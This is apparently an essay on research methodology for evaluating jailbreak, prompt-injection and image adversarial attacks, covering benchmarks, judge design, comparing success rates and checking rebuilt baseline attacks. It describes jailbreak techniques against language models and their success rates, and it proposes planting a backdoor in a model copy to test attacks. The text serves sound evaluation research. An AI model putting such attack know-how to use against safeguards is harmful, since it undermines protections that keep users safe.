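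For language models, the attacker's goal is also part of the threat model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful if the model takes an action unrelated to the user's request, even a harmless one, such as logging somebody's vital signs while booking a tutor. They chose these goals to test whether a model obeys planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. They also switched off the protections that normally surround Google's Gemini models. Their success rates are a fair measure of the model without those protections, but would be unfair to a product that claims only to block harmful actions with all its protections on.

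### Who should pay for the attack?

Defence developers put very different amounts of work into breaking their own systems. *MINE* (2026) tested its prompt-injection filter against one attack, designed with full knowledge of the filter. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. The paper also ran this attack on rival defences without adapting it to them, so their true results may be worse than reported. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) went further and trained a separate attacker model against each version of its target, including the undefended one, which made the effort spent attacking each version close to equal.

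A strong attack doesn't always need many queries. Nasr and colleagues count 256,000 queries for GCG to find one short string (500 steps of 512 queries each), while their own search stopped at 800 per scenario. That is at most 64,000 queries over 80 scenarios for each combination of model and defence, and the search usually found a successful attack much sooner. Human attackers still succeeded more often. In 29 scenarios attacked by both the search and human contestants, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The contest offered $20,000 in prizes, which many university groups could not afford for every paper.

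There is a good case for asking a defence's developers to attack it first, because they claim it is robust and know better than anyone where it might be weak. They also have a conflict of interest, since a successful attack would ruin their paper. Outsiders don't have that conflict, but they usually test the defence after publication, when other people may already rely on it.

Withheld code adds to the work of testing a defence. Kurakin and colleagues write that almost nobody can rerun the published adaptive attackers when a new model comes out, because their developers keep the code or the attacker models private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open attacker, Siren, and it had a very low success rate in their tests. Each defence team therefore has to build its own attacker, and a small team is likely to build a weak one. Developers who withhold an attacker could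 reduce this work by running it for others on request.

Nasr and colleagues suggest that academic developers should spend some time attacking their defence by hand, then release it in a form that others can easily attack. Companies, they suggest, should also pay for human testers and tell them exactly how the defence works. Asking more of companies seems reasonable, because they profit from a defence and their customers suffer if it fails.

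Developers with little money can also make a smaller claim. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A team that could afford only ten attempts per task could honestly publish the 33.6% if it stated the number of attempts and left the defence open for others to test with a hundred.

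## Can results be taken from other papers or shared benchmarks instead?

Researchers who can't rebuild a baseline attack can quote its published result or look it up in a shared benchmark, but the experiments behind two published results seldom match. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists ten papers on automated attacks against language models that used nine different setups. The only papers that shared a setup were GCG with AutoDAN, and PAIR with TAP.

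### The ATTA case

*Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and Shan, 2021) proposes AITL, which chooses a combination of image transformations, such as scaling and cropping, to suit each picture. To compare it with ATTA, an earlier attack in which a neural network transforms the images, Yuan and colleagues copied ATTA's success rates from its paper. They did so because ATTA's code hadn't been released, the paper gave too little detail to rebuild the attack, and they got no reply to their emails. In both papers, the attacks prepared their images on Inception-v3.

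| Target | ATTA (quoted) | AITL |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-101, undefended | 44.8% | 88.8% |
| Three adversarially trained models (average) | 23.9% | 59.7% |
| HGD defence | 85.9% | 50.4% |
| R&P defence | 83.2% | 46.9% |
| NIPS-r3 defence | 89.5% | 59.9% |
| FD defence | 84.4% | 73.0% |
| ComDefend defence | 79.9% | 83.2% |
| RS defence | 47.4% | 39.5% |

ATTA loses badly on the first two rows and wins on five of the last six. Yuan and colleagues doubt its figures because it would be odd for an attack to fool strong defences far more often than an undefended model. They suspect ATTA overfits to those defences. They also point out that the ATTA paper's results for common baselines, including MI-FGSM, differ a lot from those in other papers, perhaps because the settings were different.

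ATTA's published results, quoted in that row, are a reason not to claim that AITL is the stronger attack on those six defences. They can't show which attack is stronger, because the 35-point difference on HGD could come from the attacks, different test images or a different copy of the defence. Yuan and colleagues put the comparison in an appendix and state their doubts beside it, which seems better than leaving ATTA out or testing a guess at how it works. Still, a reader who sees only their main tables won't learn that ATTA's reported rates are higher on most of these defences.

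A baseline that both papers ran can help readers judge a quoted number. Suppose an old paper reports a 60% success rate for its attack and 40% for MI-FGSM, while a new paper reports 50% for its own attack and 20% for MI-FGSM. The old attack's success rate is 10 points higher, but its gain over MI-FGSM is 10 points smaller. Neither comparison is reliable, since a gain in one setting may not carry over to another. But the 20-point difference between the two MI-FGSM results shows that the experiments differed in some way that matters.

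### One set of answers, several success rates

Quoted numbers are even less reliable for language models, because the judge can differ too. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers and found four kinds of judge: people, lists of refusal phrases, chat models and purpose-built classifiers. With a phrase list, any answer containing none of the phrases counts as a success. Phrase lists were the second most common method, at 23.1%, partly because later authors wanted results comparable with earlier ones.

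The lists of refusal phrases differ. The GCG paper's list includes "I cannot" and even "Hello!", but not "illegal". A later list adds "illegal", which catches more refusals but also means that an answer is counted as a refusal if it complies and then warns that the act is illegal.

Suppose a model answers ten harmful requests. The table shows how many of the answers count as successes under each of four judges. The checklist judge gives partial credit for the share of the needed information that an answer contains.

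| Answers | GCG's list | Longer list | Person, yes or no | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 refuse with "I cannot" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 say only that the request is illegal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 restate the request and never answer it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 give half of the information | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 answers fully and adds that this is illegal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **ASR** | **70%** | **40%** | **30%** | **20%** |

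The longer list comes close to the person's figure partly by luck. It accepts two answers that contain nothing useful and rejects the only complete one.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target model generates can change a phrase-based ASR by up to 30%, presumably because a listed phrase has more chances to appear in a longer answer. They fixed the length at 512 tokens.

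They also compared several judges with human labels. The phrase list matched the human labels on 69.9% of answers, GPT-4 with instructions from an earlier paper on 88.4%, and their own judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, on 93.2%. The last figure is probably slightly too high, because they used the same labelled answers to refine the instructions for GPT-4, whose verdicts they then used to train their judge.

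Even perfect judges could disagree, because papers define success differently. For most requests, HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness to help from its ability. Measuring how much real harm a jailbreak could do would require a stricter rule.

### GuidedBench

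Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, apply such a rule. They surveyed 37 jailbreak papers and concluded that judges needed separate criteria for each request. They built their benchmark in three steps:

1. They collected 1,823 requests from six existing sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and kept 200, rewriting most of them. They dropped requests that were too vague, had an innocent use or didn't make models refuse in the first place.
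2. For each request, they wrote a checklist of the things and steps that a useful answer would have to contain, with 4.3 items on average. Six safety experts reviewed the lists.
3. A language model checks which items appear in an answer.

The ASR is then the average share of items found:

ASR = (1/|D|) · Σ (items found in answer i / items on checklist i)

where D is the set of requests.

The choice of requests in step 1 can matter as much as the judge. Mixtral-8x7B fails to refuse about 40% of the requests in AdvBench without any attack, so a jailbreak with a 50% success rate on those requests may have added only 10 percentage points. In HarmBench, GCG succeeds against Vicuna-7B on 65.5% of all text requests but on 90.0% of the standard ones. The full set also includes requests for copyrighted text, which count as successes only if the model reproduces the text.

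Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on five models. AutoDAN had the highest average success rate, 29.5%, although some of the ten attacks had earlier been reported to succeed more than 90% of the time. AutoDAN needs access to the model's parameters, so its average covers only the two open models, Llama 3.1-8B (42.4%) and Llama 2-7B (16.6%).

Huang and colleagues see the drop from 90% to 30% as evidence that earlier papers exaggerated the danger. That is probably partly right, but the two scales differ. An attack that obtains half of the items on every checklist scores 50%, while a yes-or-no judge might give it 100%. A small model may also be willing to help but not know enough to fill in the checklist, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean its safety training worked.

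### Do the evaluators agree?

Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-v1.5-pro) scored every answer. Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report that checklists cut the variance between these evaluators by at least 76.03%.

| Scoring method | Average variance | Reduction with checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 0.0077 | |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0429 | 82.1% |
| HarmBench | 0.0435 | 82.3% |
| PAIR's judge | 0.0450 | 82.9% |

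The reductions in the table are recalculated from the variances. The headline figure of "at least" 76.03% matches a comparison with just one component of the StrongREJECT score, which measures how specific an answer is. Against another component, which measures how convincing the answer is, the reduction is only 72.6%, so "at least" is not quite accurate. Against overall scores, the reductions are larger than 76.03%.

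Some of the reduction in variance is arithmetic, because partial credit makes each disagreement smaller even if the evaluators disagree just as often. If one of three evaluators disagrees with the others on a yes-or-no verdict, the variance of their scores is 2/9, or about 0.22. If one disagrees about a single item on a four-item checklist, the variance is a sixteenth of that, about 0.014.

Expert labels give more direct evidence that the checklists work. Two experts labelled 700 answers and agreed with each other on 93.4% of them. DeepSeek-V3, which produced the published scores, agreed with one expert on 97.1% and with the other on 94.9%. The model therefore seems to apply the checklists about as the experts do, although agreement can't show that the checklists contain the right items.

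The most useful finding for comparing attacks may be that the model-based judges ranked them in broadly the same order. One phrase list almost reversed the order of the attacks that need no access to the target model's parameters. A researcher who uses a decent model to judge every attack may therefore rank them correctly even if the success rates are too high.

### What shared benchmarks fix

A shared benchmark fixes such choices in advance. For images, the standard tool is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks (APGD with two different losses, FAB and Square Attack) and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. It has no settings to tune. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack with a fixed limit for each dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, so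 it can overrate one that happens to disrupt all four attacks. RobustBench's rules restrict some of the defences most likely to do this, such as those with random parts.

JailbreakBench does a similar job for language models. It fixes 100 requests and the scoring, and keeps a public collection of attack prompts that others can rerun. HarmBench has more requests and includes code for the attacks. The table compares it with GuidedBench and the shared test that Fang and colleagues ran on their 30 re-implemented jailbreaks.

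| | HarmBench | GuidedBench | Jailbreak Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 510 | 200 | AdvBench |
| Judge | fine-tuned Llama 2 | DeepSeek-V3 with checklists | GPT-4o |
| Attacks | 18 | 10 | 30 |
| Target models | 33 | 5 | 10 |
| Newest OpenAI model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.1 |

### How HarmBench changed its attacks

A result listed under an attack's name in a benchmark may come from an adapted attack. Mazeika and colleagues used the original code for most of theirs, but made several changes:

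- They re-implemented two early attacks from the paper that proposed them, with small changes to make them stronger.
- They rewrote parts of GCG to run faster.
- They adapted four older attacks, including AutoPrompt, using ideas from GCG.
- Where an attack used a commercial model as a helper, they substituted Mixtral 8x7B. This cut costs and made it possible to compare computation, but they acknowledge that it can weaken the attack.
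- They left out several attacks. One needed code that its authors hadn't fully released, and another's code gave poor results on all but very short target texts.

The weaker helper may have hurt TAP, an attack in which one model repeatedly revises a prompt while another scores the results. TAP succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 36.4% of the time, while prompts that Mazeika and colleagues had prepared earlier, with GPT-4 as both the scorer and the target, succeeded 58.5% of the time. An attack aimed directly at a model should normally beat ready-made prompts. But GPT-4 is closely related to GPT-4 Turbo, so the scorer may not explain the whole difference.

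In HarmBench, PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, succeeded 16.6% of the time on average, while sending the harmful requests unchanged succeeded more than 25% of the time. PAP may have scored low partly because its fine-tuned rewriting model hadn't been released, so Mazeika and colleagues used a version that relies on prompting. HarmBench also averages over all five rewrites of a request, though an attacker needs only one to work. If each rewrite succeeded independently 16.6% of the time, at least one of the five would work about 60% of the time. The real figure would be lower because rewrites of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. A new attack that scored 30% in HarmBench therefore wouldn't necessarily be stronger than PAP as originally designed.

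Huang and colleagues argue that HarmBench's judge accepts too many failed answers. They looked at answers that only rephrased the request, which a judge should normally reject. HarmBench's judge accepted 63.6% of these, a phrase list accepted 87.6%, and their own checklists accepted 5.2%. This evidence is imperfect because another language model picked out the failed answers, and a few of them did contain harmful details. Huang and colleagues also argue that existing request sets, including HarmBench, contain requests unsuitable for testing jailbreaks.

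### Thirty attacks on ten models

The common test by Fang and colleagues shows how much results for individual target models can differ from the average. The table gives the results for three of the ten models.

| Target model | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

Six attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1, including TAP, which had a reported success rate of 94% on GPT-4o. JAIL-CON-CIT, a 2025 attack, succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 100% on Qwen3-14B, but 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. Half of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, yet Mousetrap, which makes the model reconstruct a disguised request in several steps, succeeded 82% of the time.

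The best type of attack also depends on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that use the target's replies to improve their prompts averaged 71.5%, while those that try many variants and keep the best averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the first type averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%. A researcher who used the GPT-4 results to choose a baseline for GPT-5.1 would probably choose a weak one.

The average also depends on which attacks are included, as in the tests of image defences. Without the six attacks that always failed, GPT-5.1's average would be 36.9%.

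Fang and colleagues ran every attack with the default settings from its original paper, so TAP's 0% may only mean that those settings don't suit GPT-5.1.

### What comparability costs

Untuned settings are one price of a common test. Tuning 30 attacks for each of ten models would mean 300 separate searches.

A bug in a shared benchmark can also affect every paper that copies its results, rather than a single paper's comparison, as could have happened with DeepSec's figure for FGSM. Many people read and run shared code, so somebody is more likely to find the bug, but papers that have already quoted the old number will still be wrong after the code is fixed.

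Lists of attacks and targets also go out of date. HarmBench came out in February 2024, and its newest targets include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Mazeika and colleagues left out the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models because OpenAI hadn't guaranteed access to them beyond June 2024. They built their judge from an open model for a similar reason. The common test of the 30 jailbreaks has newer attacks and targets, but it uses GPT-4o as the judge and takes its behaviours from AdvBench, which has only 58 distinct harmful behaviours by Mazeika and colleagues' count.

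Updating a benchmark creates a different problem, because an average over 30 attacks can't be compared with next year's average over 40. Fang and colleagues suggest numbered versions, with repeated tests to keep older results comparable. Publishing each attack's result separately would also help, since readers could then average over the attacks that two versions share.

The last drawback is overfitting, which happens when researchers improve their score on the benchmark without improving the attack or defence in general. Mazeika and colleagues give an example from their own defence, R2D2, which trains a model against GCG. They compare the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. The figures are attack success rates.

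| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 would look almost unbreakable in a benchmark made up only of GCG and its close relatives. HarmBench also includes other kinds of attacks, and Mazeika and colleagues report that R2D2 is weaker against some of them.

Attacks can overfit to a judge in the same way. PAIR and TAP used the same judge to guide their search and to score the final result, so the judge's mistakes could inflate their scores. HarmBench therefore sets aside 100 requests for development and supplies a separate judge to use with them. This helps, but the development judge also made 26 of the final judge's 41 mistakes on the labelled answers, so an attack that learned to exploit one judge's mistakes could often fool the other.

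These drawbacks matter less when researchers use a benchmark to choose baselines than when they copy its numbers. Someone testing a new jailbreak on GPT-5.1 could learn from the benchmark that JAIL-CON-CIT is a strong baseline, then run and tune it under the same conditions as the new attack. If they instead picked TAP because it is better known, and ran it with its old settings, the new attack might need only one success to beat it.

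## How can an adapted attack be checked and reported?

A success rate of 0%, like TAP's on GPT-5.1, can mean either that the model resists the attack or that the researchers set it up badly. They can often tell which by starting from a version of the attack that they know works and moving towards the new target in small steps.

1. **Reproduce the original result in its original setting.** Run the attack on the old model with the old data, settings and judge. A shortfall is easier to trace here than on a new model. A match means less if the original setting was so easy that almost any version of the attack would succeed.
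2. **Compare intermediate outputs with the official code.** Two programs can reach the same success rate by different routes. For an image attack, fix the random seed and compare the first gradient, the loss after each step and the final image. For a jailbreak, compare the prompts and the number of retries. Fang and colleagues did this with Past Tense, an attack that rewords a request up to 20 times. On three requests, the original and the rebuilt version succeeded on the same two and failed on the third, though one success took the rebuilt version three tries instead of one.
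3. **Change one element at a time.** Switch to the new model but keep the old data, then switch the data, then the judge, and record the success rate after each change. If it drops from 90% to 30% at one step, that step is the place to look for a mistake.
4. **Tune on separate data**, with equal effort for the baseline and the new attack.
5. **Run the final comparison once**, with both attacks on the same test inputs. Keep the result for every input as well as the average.

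### When the original result can't be repeated

The first step is impossible if the original model has disappeared or its paper omits a vital setting. If the official code still runs, researchers can instead check their own version by running both on any model they have and comparing the results. If there is no official code, they can compare against a library's version or another team's, although two teams may have misread the paper in the same way.

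Researchers who have nothing to compare their adapted attack with can at least test it on a model it should break. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any new attack on models that are known to be weak or were deliberately made weak, because it is easy to design an attack that never works. An undefended copy of the target serves the same purpose. This test catches only gross errors, since an attack that is half as effective as it should be may still succeed against an undefended model. The researchers then have to state in their paper that nobody has confirmed the original result, and it is safer to label the baseline "our version of" the old attack.

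### Tests that need no published result

Some tests check for properties that any working attack has, so they are useful even without an original result to compare against. Carlini and colleagues list several in their 2019 guide, mostly for image classifiers.

**An attack's success rate should approach 100% when the attacker may change the image without limit.** Such an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so an image that fools the model exists. An attack that can't find one isn't working, however strong the defence is.

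**Success should not fall when the attacker gains power.** An attacker with a larger limit or fuller access can do everything a weaker one can. A 100-step attack should therefore do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that can only query the model. It helps to compare the results image by image. If the query attack succeeds on many images that the gradient attack misses, something is probably making the gradients unreliable, even if the gradient attack succeeds more often overall. Random noise is about the weakest attack, so any success it has where the real attack failed suggests that the real attack may not be working properly.

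Sabre, the image defence with the rewritten code, failed this test in its own paper. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* points out that Sabre appeared more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. The Sabre paper also reported 30% accuracy for an older defence, PGD adversarial training, where earlier work had found over 90%. This error made a competing defence look worse, and a comparison with published figures would have exposed it.

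**Success should level off as the number of iterations grows.** If doubling the iterations still adds successes, the researchers stopped the attack too early. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a limit of 8/255, attacks with full access to the model generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, while attacks that only query the model may need over 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues say that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Leveling off is only weak evidence by itself that an attack works well, because the success rate also levels off when an attack gets stuck.

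They call their whole checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

### Six signs of a failing attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces software that monitors a gradient attack as it runs and flags six kinds of failure.

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
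|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be calculated | Part of the model has no usable gradient | Use a smooth stand-in for that part when calculating the gradient |
| The loss jumps after tiny random changes to the image | The gradient is mostly noise | Average it over many random changes |
| The search found a fooling image, but the final image fails | The code returns the last image instead of the best | Keep the best image |
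| The loss is still improving at the end | Too few steps, or steps too small | Use more or larger steps |
| The image fools the surrogate but not the target | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include that part in the attack |
| The attack fails even without a limit | The search is stuck | Change the loss function |

The fourth sign, for example, depends on how much the attack improved in its last ten steps:

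D = (Lₙ₋₁₀ − Lₙ) / (L₀ − Lₙ)

where Lₙ is the lowest loss that the attack has reached by step n, its last. If the lowest loss went from 5.0 at the start to 1.4 ten steps before the end and 1.0 at the end, D is 0.4/4.0, or 10%. The software flags anything from 1% upwards.

The order of the checks saves time. The first two need only about ten images and come before the attack, because an attack that follows useless gradients isn't worth running on the whole test set. The next three come after the attack, and the last check is needed only if the attack still fails.

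Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences, with 100 test images for each. The table gives each model's accuracy under the original and repaired attacks.

| Defence | What was wrong with the attack | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-WTA | Noisy gradient, best image discarded, too few steps | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | The same three faults | 32% | 0% |
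| Ensemble of varied models | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| TWS, a detector | Gradient not rescaled, too few steps | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Compression left out of the attack | 74% | 1% |
| DNR, a detector | Gradient not rescaled, search stuck | 75% | 3% |

For k-WTA, the attack found a fooling image and then discarded it in 23% of cases. Keeping those images would presumably have cut the 67% to about 44% before any other repair. Pintor and colleagues found the same fault in the PGD code of the popular libraries Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks, so a researcher can inherit it just by using one of them.

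Pintor and colleagues chose defences whose original tests were mostly known to be faulty, so the table doesn't show how often the software would detect an unknown fault. It correctly showed no signs of failure on two sound tests. The sixth sign appeared for all six further models, and Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable, but they report no repaired attack that lowers the models' accuracy. Some of these may be false alarms, because an attack that gets stuck on a few images when there is no limit on how much it can change them may still work well within a small limit. The absence of signs doesn't prove that an attack is strong either, because the software checks only for known failures.

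### Planting an image for the attack to find

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct check, called the binarization test because the altered model has only two classes. The tester alters the model so that a fooling image certainly exists within the limit, then sees whether the attack finds it.

1. Keep every layer of the model except the last, so that whatever makes the model hard to attack stays in place.
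2. Take a test image and make many slightly altered copies that lie well inside the limit, plus one or more that lie exactly on it.
3. Train a new last layer to give the original and the inner copies one label and the copies on the limit another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the attack on the altered model. The copies on the limit have the "wrong" label, so at least one correct answer exists.
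5. Repeat this for many images. The score is the share on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

A random attack gets about as many tries as the real one. If the random attack does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative. A test can also be too hard, because the planted image may be harder to find than the real model's fooling images. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore start with a hard version and make it easier until the attack passes, and an attack that never passes fails the test. When an attack does pass, they check that the random attack still does much worse.

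Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. The attack used to test a defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04, so it missed the planted image 96% of the time, because a mistake in the code let part of the model keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

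The test can also distinguish stronger attacks from weaker ones. For another defence, accuracy was 32.32% under ordinary PGD, 8.16% under AutoPGD and 0.71% under the FAB attack. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, PGD and AutoPGD started to miss the planted image, while FAB kept finding it.

A defence with a detector needs two tests, because an attack has to both fool the model and avoid detection. The first test uses a planted image that the detector misses. The second uses one that the detector catches, which the attack still has to find. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test but is unlikely to pass both.

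Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the test was so easy that the random attack succeeded over 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the researchers had aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model when the original prediction was wrong. The test couldn't reveal this mistake because the altered model is always right at the start. Four improved attacks failed the test although they broke the real defences, so a low score doesn't prove that an attack is useless.

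This test seems well suited to an adapted attack with no original result to match, because it provides a known answer on the new model. But it requires access to the model's layers, so outsiders can't run it on a commercial service.

### Tests for language models

These tests are hard to apply to language models. A jailbreak can usually contain any text, so there is often no limit to remove. There is also no equivalent of replacing the cat image with a dog image, because no text is certain to make a given model comply. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) concludes that the old tests can't be applied directly, because even unconstrained attacks at the time failed without considerable manual effort. Automated attacks have improved since, but a failed jailbreak still doesn't prove that the attack is faulty.

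Levelling off is also weaker evidence here that an attack has reached the model's limit. Nasr and colleagues stress that people often still beat automated attacks, so an automated search that has stopped improving may have reached only its own limit.

One workable substitute is to count a test only if the attack first meets a minimum standard. *Fool's Gold* (2026) does this when testing a defence against attacks that strip the safety training from open models. The defence answers harmful requests with plausible but flawed instructions. Before the researchers measure how well it worked, each attacked model must refuse at most 20% of a reserved set of harmful requests, produce degenerate text at most 25% of the time, and give answers that a judge accepts as real compliance. If the attack falls short, the researchers search for a stronger one and the defence gets no credit. The same rule could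 apply to a jailbreak, which would first have to succeed on an undefended model.

A closer equivalent of the binarization test would be to train a backdoor into a copy of the target, so that the copy complies after a known short string. Researchers could then check whether an attack such as GCG finds that string or another that works. The string might be much harder to find than an ordinary jailbreak, so a success would be more informative than a failure.

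An attack can also be checked against a mathematically proven lower limit on robustness. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this limit from the upper limit that an attack gives. If an attack pushes accuracy below the proven minimum, either the proof is wrong or the attack has violated the threat model, for instance by changing more of the text than is allowed. This check would work for few adapted jailbreaks, because the paper's guarantees apply only to a particular detector under particular conditions and don't cover attacks that insert or delete text.

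### Is 43 out of 50 a failed reproduction?

Suppose a paper reports that its attack succeeded on 47 of 50 requests, and the rebuilt attack succeeds on 43. The success rates are 94% and 86%, a shortfall of 8 points. If the two runs are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the shortfall is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is 50. This comes to 8 ± 12 points, or from −4 to +20. The rebuilt attack could be slightly stronger than the original or much weaker, so the data show neither a failed reproduction nor a faithful one.

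A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish a match, though researchers often treat it as one. With few enough requests, almost no difference is significant. An equivalence test requires researchers who claim a match to show that any difference is small. Before running the attack, they choose a margin, such as 5 points, that they consider too small to matter. They then calculate an interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, which in the example runs from −2 to +18. They may call the rebuilt attack faithful only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If the whole interval lies outside the margin, the reproduction failed. In the example, the interval lies partly inside and partly outside, so the result is inconclusive.

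The margin for matching the original result should be well below the lead claimed for the new attack. A baseline that matches it only to within 10 points can't support a claim that the new attack is 6 points better.

Showing equivalence within a smaller margin requires more requests. If both versions have a true success rate of 90%, researchers need about 620 requests per version for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, which is more than HarmBench contains. For a margin of 10 points, they need about 155.

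A fixed cut-off on the measured gap, like the 10-point rule for repairs in Jailbreak Foundry, takes less work but can often miss a true gap larger than the cut-off. With 50 requests, a rebuilt attack whose true success rate is 75%, compared with 90% for the original, would go unrepaired about 30% of the time.

### Paired tests

Running the official code and the rebuilt version on the same requests gives a more precise comparison than running each on a separate set of the same size. Some requests are easy for any attack and some are hard, and pairing the results removes this source of variation. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the requests on which one version succeeds and the other fails.

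Suppose both versions succeed on 43 requests, only the original succeeds on 4, and both fail on the last 3. The totals are again 47 and 43. If the versions were equally good, each of the 4 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one. The chance that all 4 favor the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, so the difference could still be luck. With 6 disagreements, the chance that all favor the same version would be about 3%.

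The four requests are also the best place to look for the bug. If all of them are long, for example, the rebuilt version may be truncating its input.

A paired test needs the result for each request, which is a good reason to publish those results as well as an overall figure such as "94%". If the attack involves randomness, running each request several times gives a steadier estimate, but ten runs of 50 requests are not equivalent to 500 different requests because runs on the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

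### A model disclosure

Suppose a paper reports that its new jailbreak beats an old one by 66% to 58% on a new open model. The old attack scored 43 out of 50 in its original setting. A full disclosure could fit in half a page of the appendix.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the code | Official code, release 1.2, with three changes. Modified version in the supplement. |
| Change 1 | The new model's own chat template, because the old template doesn't fit it. |
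| Change 2 | An open helper model, because the original commercial one is no longer available. Effect unknown. |
| Change 3 | Replies of up to 512 tokens instead of 150, to match the new attack. Effect on development requests: +2 points. |
| Original setting | 43 of 50, compared with 47 of 50 published. Same target, requests and judge, but the new helper model. Shortfall of 8 points (95% interval −4 to +20). Equivalence within 5 points not shown. |
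| Tuning | 20 configurations of each attack on 100 development requests. Old attack on the test requests: 51% with published settings, 58% tuned. |
| Budget | At most 100 calls to the target per request for each attack. Calls to helper models: about 80 for the old attack, 20 for the new one. |
| Final comparison | 200 test requests. Lead of 8 points (paired 95% interval 2 to 14). |
| Contact with the authors | Code and results sent six weeks before submission. The authors found one wrong default, now corrected, and had no view on the helper model. |
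| Remaining uncertainty | Favours the new attack. The helper model may have weakened the old one by more than 8 points. |

The interval of 2 to 14 points covers only chance variation in which requests were chosen for the test. It doesn't cover the possibility that re-implementing the baseline weakened it, which could account for the new attack's whole lead. Without the last row, a reader would miss this and conclude that the new attack is better. The paper can claim that the new attack beats this version of the old one, but it needs more evidence to claim that the new attack beats the original.

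Contacting the original authors takes little effort and can catch errors that no test would. They want the baseline to be strong, which helps offset any interest the people who rebuilt it have in a weak one.

### Checklists and artifact review

Conference checklists already cover part of this. Recent editions of the NeurIPS checklist cover experimental settings and how authors chose them, the uncertainty in the results, and the compute used. The guidance on code also mentions scripts for the baselines. The checklist doesn't cover whether a rebuilt baseline matches the original, what was changed in it, or who benefits from any remaining doubt.

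Short answers can also satisfy a checklist without giving readers much information. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, includes a completed copy of the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. The entry on accuracy without an attack is "We reported". The entry on the attacks' settings refers to a figure, as do three others. The entry on the threat model lists what the defence lacks, such as a detector, but not what the attacker may do. The figure may well contain good evidence, but the checklist doesn't help a reader judge it.

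In artifact review, reviewers run a paper's code and check that it produces the reported results. This catches missing files and invented numbers, but not weak baselines. For example, when Carlini reran DeepSec's FGSM code, the attack's low success rate barely changed. A reviewer would have confirmed that rate without learning that a correct version succeeds about twice as often.

Artifact reviewers could close much of this gap by also asking for the baseline's result in its original setting, alongside the published result. This would add work to an already demanding process, and it wouldn't help when the original model is no longer available. But authors who had followed the procedure would already have the result, and reviewers would only need to rerun the experiment.
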